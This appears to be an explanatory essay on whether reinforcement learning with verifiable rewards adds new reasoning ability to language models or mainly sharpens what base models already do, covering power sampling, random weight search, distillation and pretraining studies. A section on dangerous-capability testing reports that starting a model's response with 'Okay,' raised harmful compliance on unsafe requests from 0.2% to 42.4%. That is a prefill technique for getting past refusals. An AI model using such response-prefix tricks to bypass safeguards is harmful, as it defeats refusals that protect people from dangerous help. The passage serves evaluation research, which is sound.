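If RLVR mostly shifts probability towards responses the base model already favours, a sampler that makes the same shift should give similar scores without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by trying to sample each complete response $y$ with probability proportional to $q(y)^\alpha$, where $q(y)$ is its probability under the base model. They set $\alpha = 4$, so a response twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

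This "power sampling" differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a response can begin with A, which has one possible continuation, or B, which has three. The complete response that begins with A has a probability of 40%, and each of the three that begin with B has a probability of 20%. Squaring the probabilities of complete responses gives A a weight of $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and B a weight of $3 \times 0.2^2 = 0.12$, so A becomes the more likely opening. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the probabilities of the first tokens, 40% and 60%, which makes B even more likely.

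Exact power sampling would require the probability of every possible response, so Karan and Du approximate it. The program generates a block of 192 tokens, picks a random point in the text so far, and has the model rewrite everything after that point. It then accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours text to which the base model assigns higher probability. After ten rewrites, it adds the next block. The method uses no verifier, but Karan and Du chose $\alpha$ by comparing results, including accuracy on MATH500. Accuracy was fairly stable for values above 2, so choosing $\alpha$ this way probably helped only a little.

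Their GRPO models trained on MATH. All scores are percentages:

| Model | Benchmark | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
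| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

For the Qwen models, power sampling came within 4 points of GRPO in mathematics and beat it in code. Power sampling beat GRPO by more on Phi, but that result is less informative because GRPO barely improved Phi in mathematics and made it worse at code. On MATH500, lowering the temperature alone gave about three quarters of power sampling's gain for one Qwen model and five eighths for the other.

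Power sampling didn't reduce coverage in the way RL often does. On MATH500, its pass@k for Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed above GRPO's for $k$ greater than 1, and above the base model's until the two converged at large $k$. But each power-sampled attempt used about 8.84 times as many tokens as an ordinary one, so the same number of attempts took more computation. That multiplier was for solutions averaging 679 tokens, and it grows in proportion to the length of the response. With the same settings, it would be about 114 for the 8,793 tokens that DeepSeek-R1 averages on competition problems.

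Faster versions soon followed. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports cutting the delay more than tenfold, and *Power-SMC* (2026) reports a speed-up of 7 to 40 times at similar accuracy. *Scalable Power Sampling* says its results strongly support the view that the reasoning abilities credited to RL are largely latent in the base model.

*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) disputes part of this explanation, arguing that the samplers never reach the sharpened distribution and instead work as a search for likely text. In its experiments, training models to match the sharpened distribution more faithfully produced only modest gains, which varied by model, and sometimes led to problems with response length. Best-of-N did as well or better. If this is right, the earlier results still show evidence of ability in the base model, because the search relies on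 that model's own probabilities, but they give less support to the claim that sharpening explains the gains from RL.

Exact sharpening can make answers worse. Suppose a model reaches the correct answer through six solutions, each with a probability of 10%, and a wrong answer through one solution with a probability of 40%. Squaring these probabilities and renormalizing lowers the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 27%, because each correct solution is less likely than the wrong one. Majority voting over ordinary attempts would usually have chosen the correct answer.

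### Random weight changes with voting

*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) replaces training with a guessing method called RandOpt, which makes thousands of copies of a model and adds small random changes to the parameters of each. It tests every copy on training problems with known answers, keeps the best (usually 50), and has them vote on new problems. Gan and Isola found that, with equal training computation, RandOpt mostly matched or beat PPO and GRPO on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

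They conclude that large pretrained models are surrounded by a "thicket" of specialists, so even random search can find useful changes. The share of random changes that helped rose with model size, and random search did not improve the very small GPT-2. This fits the view that most of a model's ability comes from pretraining.

RandOpt does use an answer key, and its main comparison is between 50 votes and a single attempt by the RL-trained models, which Gan and Isola acknowledge puts those models at a disadvantage. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, voting over 50 attempts raised the RL-trained models to about 79%. RandOpt was much less effective with one copy than with 50, but distillation can reduce the computation that voting requires. When Gan and Isola distilled the 50 copies into a single Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct model, it scored 84.3% on GSM8K, compared with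 79.8% before distillation and 87.1% for the vote.

On GSM8K, 19.0 percentage points of the improvement came from problems where the original model had the right answer in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from problems it had answered wrongly. Even those 12.3 points aren't evidence that the method made new problems solvable, because they come from comparing a vote with the original model's single answer. The original model might have solved many of those problems with 50 attempts of its own.

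*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) offers a simpler explanation. Its experiments left the weights unchanged and added random amounts to the scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities. With the same selection and voting, this matched or beat random weight changes on most reasoning tasks. The paper attributes the gains to varied answers, selection on problems with known answers, and voting. On this account, the original model could already produce the better answers, and explaining the gains doesn't require assuming that specialists surround it.

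### Testing for dangerous capabilities

For dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a computer system, a rare success can matter as much as a common one. An exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a security flaw, either works or doesn't, so the attacker has a verifier. An attacker with a copy of the target software can make hundreds of attempts in private and use only the one that works.

A test with one attempt per task can easily miss rare successes. If a model has a 1% chance of success on each of 50 tasks, it has a 61% chance of failing all of them. Yet an attacker who made 299 attempts at any one of those tasks would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Even ten attempts per task are far too few to rule out a success probability above 0.1%, which by the rule of three would take about 3,000 straight failures.

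Pass@k can also overstate the danger when failed attempts have consequences. Suppose an attacker has to test each attempt on a live system, and each failure has a 2% chance of being detected and ending the attack. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, the attacker succeeds before being caught at most about 34% of the time, however many attempts they planned. In biology, someone who can't tell a sound laboratory protocol from a flawed one would have to try each in the lab, which could take weeks. In both cases, the accuracy of the model's first answer, or of its most common one, is a better guide to the risk than pass@k.

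Repeated attempts can also give evaluators some warning of what further training might achieve. On every benchmark in the Olmo table above, the base model's pass@16 was higher than the RL-trained model's pass@1. An evaluator who sampled 16 attempts per problem would have seen that the base model could solve far more problems than its single-attempt score suggested. But pass@16 isn't an upper limit on what training can achieve.

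Many attempts with one prompt may miss behaviour that appears when the response begins differently. Wang, Dravid and colleagues gave 200 unsafe requests to the base version of Olmo-3-7B. Its responses were harmful 0.2% of the time when they began with a blank line and then "Okay", and 42.4% of the time when they began directly with "Okay,". These figures measure whether the model complies more than how skilled it is, but refusals can hide a model's skills from an evaluator, and anyone who runs a downloaded model can choose how its responses begin.

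## What pretraining, distillation and reinforcement learning each contribute

Developers train a reasoning model in stages that use different sources of text. In pretraining, the model learns mainly from text written by people. In distillation, it learns from a teacher model's solutions. In RLVR, it learns from its own attempts, and the only outside feedback is the verifier's grade.

A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information, so the 5.3 million attempts in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run gave the model at most 5.3 million bits about which answers were right, or about two thirds of a megabyte. The 800,000 samples that DeepSeek used for distillation would contain 800 million tokens even if they averaged only 1,000 tokens each. A few bits can still change a model's behaviour greatly if it already has the skill. But a teacher's text can include techniques the student has never used,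 whereas RLVR can reinforce a technique only if it appears in the model's own attempts.

The stages also affect the pass@k curve differently:

| Stage | Who writes the training text | Usual effect on the pass@k curve |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and mid-training | People and other models | Sets the starting curve |
| Distillation from a stronger teacher | The teacher | Raises the curve at small and large k |
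| On-policy distillation | The student, while the teacher scores each token | Raises it at small k, with no gain at large k in the tests below |
| RLVR | The model, while a verifier marks each attempt | Raises it at small k and often lowers it at large k |

### Distillation from a stronger teacher

Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several models trained from it, including Oat-Zero, which other researchers trained with RLVR, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek trained on R1's long chains of thought. The base model overtook Oat-Zero as the number of attempts grew but stayed well below the distilled model throughout. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation, unlike RLVR, gives the student new reasoning patterns and takes it beyond the base model's limits.

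The distilled model is clearly better, but its higher curve doesn't prove that it can solve problems the base model never could. Suppose distillation made every rare success 20 times more likely. The distilled model's curve would then be higher at every $k$ until both models had solved nearly everything, even though the base model had some chance of solving every problem. When NVIDIA reported four problems that only its RL-trained model could solve, Yue and colleagues gave the starting model up to 5,120 attempts, and it solved all four. Testing distillation the same way would require giving Qwen2.5-Math-7B thousands of extra attempts at the problems that only the distilled model solved.

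The distilled model also learned to write long solutions. If its attempts are ten times as long as the base model's, comparing the two at equal computation means comparing its pass@100 with the base model's pass@1,000.

The larger difficulty is that the teacher, R1, was also trained with reinforcement learning (RL). Its solutions may be useful training data because R1 started from a much larger pretrained model, because RL improved its reasoning, or both. If RL was responsible, it expanded what the 7B student could solve indirectly, through the teacher. One test would be to train two copies of the student, one on R1's solutions and the other on correct solutions from R1's base model. If both students had the same pass@k curve, the teacher's pretraining would explain the gain.

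The fine-tuning test by Wen and colleagues comes close to this. Their 32B base model improved far more when fine-tuned on the RL-trained model's solutions than on its own correct ones. Since both models had the same pretraining, RLVR must have made the difference. But they measured accuracy with one attempt, so the test doesn't show whether RLVR had produced anything that the base model couldn't have written with enough attempts.

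### When the student learns from its own attempts

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses and the teacher only scores them. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, studied a version in which each token $y_t$ gets the advantage

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t) - \log \pi_S(y_t)$$

where $\pi_T$ and $\pi_S$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to that token after the same preceding text. If the student gave a token a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 60%, the advantage is about +1.1 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 1%, the advantage is about −3.0.

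The student therefore learns from every token, even when its final answer is wrong. But the teacher scores only what the student writes, so it will almost never reward a technique that the student uses once in a million attempts.

The student was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The two teachers, JustRL-1.5B and DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, were versions of the same model that other groups had trained with RL. Each training run lasted 100 rounds and used 25,600 responses. With JustRL as the teacher, the student's average accuracy on the AIME exams of 2024 to 2026 rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to the teacher's 39.3%. The improvement shrank as the number of attempts grew and disappeared by 256 attempts.

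Cui and colleagues then checked whether training had made any of the 90 AIME problems newly solvable. They gave each model 256 attempts per problem and listed those that only the trained student had solved. For each problem on the list, they gave the starting model another 768 attempts and read the solutions by hand. No problem survived the check:

| | JustRL as teacher | DeepScaleR as teacher |
|---|---|---|
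| Solved only after training, within 256 attempts | 5 | 5 |
| Starting model solved it with more attempts | 2 | 5 |
| Verifier had missed a valid solution by the starting model | 2 | 0 |
| Trained student's solution was invalid, and the starting model had none | 1 | 0 |
| Still solved only after training | 0 | 0 |

Chance alone could produce a few apparent gains like these, even if training had changed nothing.

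After the audit, the starting model had solved 73 of the 90 problems, and the trained students 65 and 63. Cui and colleagues point out that these totals exaggerate the loss because only the starting model got extra attempts. The students might have solved some of the 8 and 10 problems by which they trailed if they had also been given 768 more attempts. The audit tested the claim that training added nothing and found no counterexample, but it didn't measure how many problems training lost.

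This result is limited evidence about on-policy distillation because both teachers were trained from the student's own starting model. If RL hadn't enabled them to solve new problems, they had no new solutions to pass on, and in Yang's tests the problems DeepScaleR could no longer solve outnumbered those it could newly solve. R1 had much more pretraining than its 7B student. The two distillation results therefore differ in whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text, and in how much more pretraining the teacher had than the student. Either difference could explain why only one kind of distillation raised pass@k at large $k$.

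Cui and colleagues also tried a larger teacher, Qwen3-4B, with Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student, but training went wrong. By the end, 99.4% of the student's responses reached the 8,192-token limit, and 38% contained severe repetition. The teacher rarely produced such repetitive text but scored it highly when the student did. One response that repeated "T 10" more than 2,000 times was in the top tenth by teacher score. The teacher may score such text highly because repetition is easy to predict once it has begun.

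Leaving out the responses that hit the limit raised the student's average accuracy on four exams from 10.2% to 13.2%. Starting from a student that had already had supervised fine-tuning raised it to 16.4%, though that student was stronger to begin with. The coverage audit included only the two successful pairs, so it doesn't show what a student can gain from a teacher with more pretraining.

### A controlled study of pretraining, mid-training and RL

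With public models, no outsider can be sure what the base model saw in pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training models with 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial word problems. (Xiang Yue, the co-author here, did not work on the comparison by Yang Yue and colleagues.) A program generated each problem from a diagram of which quantities depend on which, then turned it into a story on a topic such as animals in a zoo. The number of arithmetic operations set the difficulty.

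The main experiment used the same base model throughout, pretrained on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then ran GRPO on 200,000 samples, changing only how hard the problems were. A solution counted as correct only if every required step matched the diagram and the final answer was right, so lucky guesses did not count.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL improved pass@1 but never pass@128, which was already close to 100%. On longer problems, the result depended on the RL data. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, where the base model still succeeded occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points on problems of that length and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations produced little progress, presumably because all attempts failed in nearly every group, which left GRPO with no training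 signal.

The gains are more convincing than those in experiments that retest only the problems a base model failed. Zhang and colleagues grouped problems by length, not by whether the base model had failed them, so bad luck on individual problems can't produce a large average gain. But a near-zero pass@128 doesn't mean the base model had no chance of solving the problems, so a sceptic could still call the improvement sharpening.

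Zhang and colleagues argue that this reconciles the two sides of the debate. In their view, Yue and colleagues found no gain because pretraining had already covered ordinary mathematics and code, while other researchers found gains because they used unfamiliar artificial tasks. This explains why RL sometimes fails to raise pass@k at large $k$, but not why RL lowers it. The base models in the 2025 experiments also sometimes had plenty of room to improve. On AIME24, the 7B model still failed 7 of 30 problems after 1,024 attempts.

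Another experiment tested how much pretraining data from a new kind of story a model needs before RL can teach it to solve longer problems of that kind. During pretraining, the model saw problems of every length in one kind of story, but only two-operation problems in a second kind. RL then trained it on both kinds at every length. When the second kind made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, RL failed to teach the model to solve longer problems of that kind. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. Pretraining had to supply the basic operations in the second kind of story here, and RL could then teach the model to combine them. The 1% threshold may not carry over to large models. In this experiment, 1% was 100 million tokens, but it would be 148 billion in DeepSeek-V3's pretraining data, and the experiment doesn't show whether the share or the amount matters.

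Finally, Zhang and colleagues varied how they divided a fixed amount of computation between RL and mid-training, which continued next-token prediction on worked solutions with 11 to 14 operations. On problems of that length, mid-training with little or no RL did best. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, which neither stage had included, spending most of the computation on RL did best, and combining it with some mid-training beat RL alone by 10.8 points. The budgets may not have been quite equal. If each RL step used 1,024 problems, the full RL run comes to about 2.1 billion tokens by the paper's formula, compared with 1 billion for full mid-training. Mid-training also had worked solutions to learn from, so its advantage on problems with 11 to 14 operations is less interesting than RL's advantage on the longer ones.

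### Why the baseline has moved

A base model in 2026 may already have learned from thousands of solutions written by a reasoning model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the Allen Institute's report on the model family that includes Olmo-3-7B, documents this best. After pretraining the base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, the developers mid-trained them on 100 billion more, including instructions and "thinking traces" to prepare them for later stages.

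OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, a reasoning model, generated some of these traces. One set demonstrates habits such as backtracking and checking one's work. Another contains solutions to problems whose answers a Python program can check, and the developers kept only the solutions that passed. A verifier had therefore separated right answers from wrong ones in that part of the data before RLVR began, much as it does during RLVR.

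Ettinger and colleagues measured the effect by running mid-training on an earlier data mix with and without the traces and instructions, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Including them raised the base model's average mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7 and its code score from 23.3 to 24.4. In a smaller test, adding two of the new reasoning datasets to web text raised the GSM8K score from 18.4 to 26.8 and the score on the programming benchmark HumanEval from 7.9 to 19.5. Anyone who used these models as the "base" in a pass@k comparison would credit the improvement to pretraining.

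The traces also affect how well RL works later. Ettinger and colleagues ran RL on two early versions of the base model with different mid-training data. The one with too little reasoning data never learned to write longer solutions, backtrack or check its work. Zhang and colleagues cite similar evidence that Llama models, after mid-training on structured reasoning, respond to RL about as well as stronger Qwen models.

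When stages depend on each other like this, there may be no correct way to divide the credit. Suppose a model scores 10% with neither traces nor RL, 20% with either one alone, and 50% with both. Whichever comes first adds 10 points, and whichever comes second adds 30. If the developer adds the traces in mid-training, RL appears to contribute 30 of the 40 points when the base and RL-trained models are compared. If the developer adds them after RL, RL appears to contribute only 10, although both orders could produce the same final model.

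Ettinger and colleagues also applied RLVR directly to the 7B base model, using 13,300 mathematics problems. Both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on AIME 2024 and 2025, and Ettinger and colleagues conclude that RLVR took the model beyond its initial capabilities. Training with random rewards produced no gain, so the model was unlikely to be just recalling exam problems. But 32 attempts are too few to support their conclusion. In Yang's controlled runs, the base model didn't overtake the GRPO models until around 200 attempts, so a model trained with RLVR could lead at 32 attempts and still fall behind the base model at higher k.

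If the Olmo base model did catch up with more attempts, it could be drawing on solutions by o4-mini rather than on reasoning it learned from human text. An estimate of what RL contributes to AI progress as a whole would also have to include the RL used to train o4-mini.

### Small models, short runs and single answers

Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Yue and colleagues tested open models with at most 32 billion parameters, Cui and colleagues audited student models with 1.5 billion, and Zhang and colleagues used models with 100 million. A larger base model could change the result in either direction. It will find more rare solutions during training, which gives RL more to reinforce, but it will also solve more of the benchmark before RL starts, which leaves RL less to add.

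The runs also differ greatly in length. A helpful technique that a model uses once in a million attempts would appear, on average, about five times in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run but only 0.03 times in one of the runs by Cui and colleagues. A short run may miss techniques that a longer one would find, although models trained in longer runs have also lost the ability to solve more problems. Post-training is still the shorter part of some projects. For the 32B version of Olmo 3 Think, pretraining and mid-training took about 47 days and all of post-training about 9. The developers later extended the RL stage and report that performance improved, but higher average scores don't show whether the model solved new problems or only became more reliable on those it could already solve.

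Yue et al., Zhang et al. and Cui et al. all tested models that write a single response without using tools. Yue et al. suggest that RL may need many turns of interaction with an environment to produce new abilities. A coding agent, for example, can run its program, read the error message and try again, so during an attempt it gets information that was in neither its pretraining data nor its prompt.

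Tools also change what counts as one attempt. If each draft of a program has a 5% chance of passing the tests, an agent that writes up to 20 independent drafts and stops when one passes will succeed 64% of the time. Its pass@1 equals the pass@20 of a base model that writes equally good drafts but only one per attempt. RL could produce this improvement by teaching the agent to run the tests and keep trying, without making its individual drafts any better.

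Measuring these curves for agents would take a lot of compute. At one million tokens per attempt, 256 attempts at each of 100 tasks would take 25.6 billion tokens, about 83 times as many as would be needed for 1,024 attempts of 10,000 tokens at each problem on an AIME exam.
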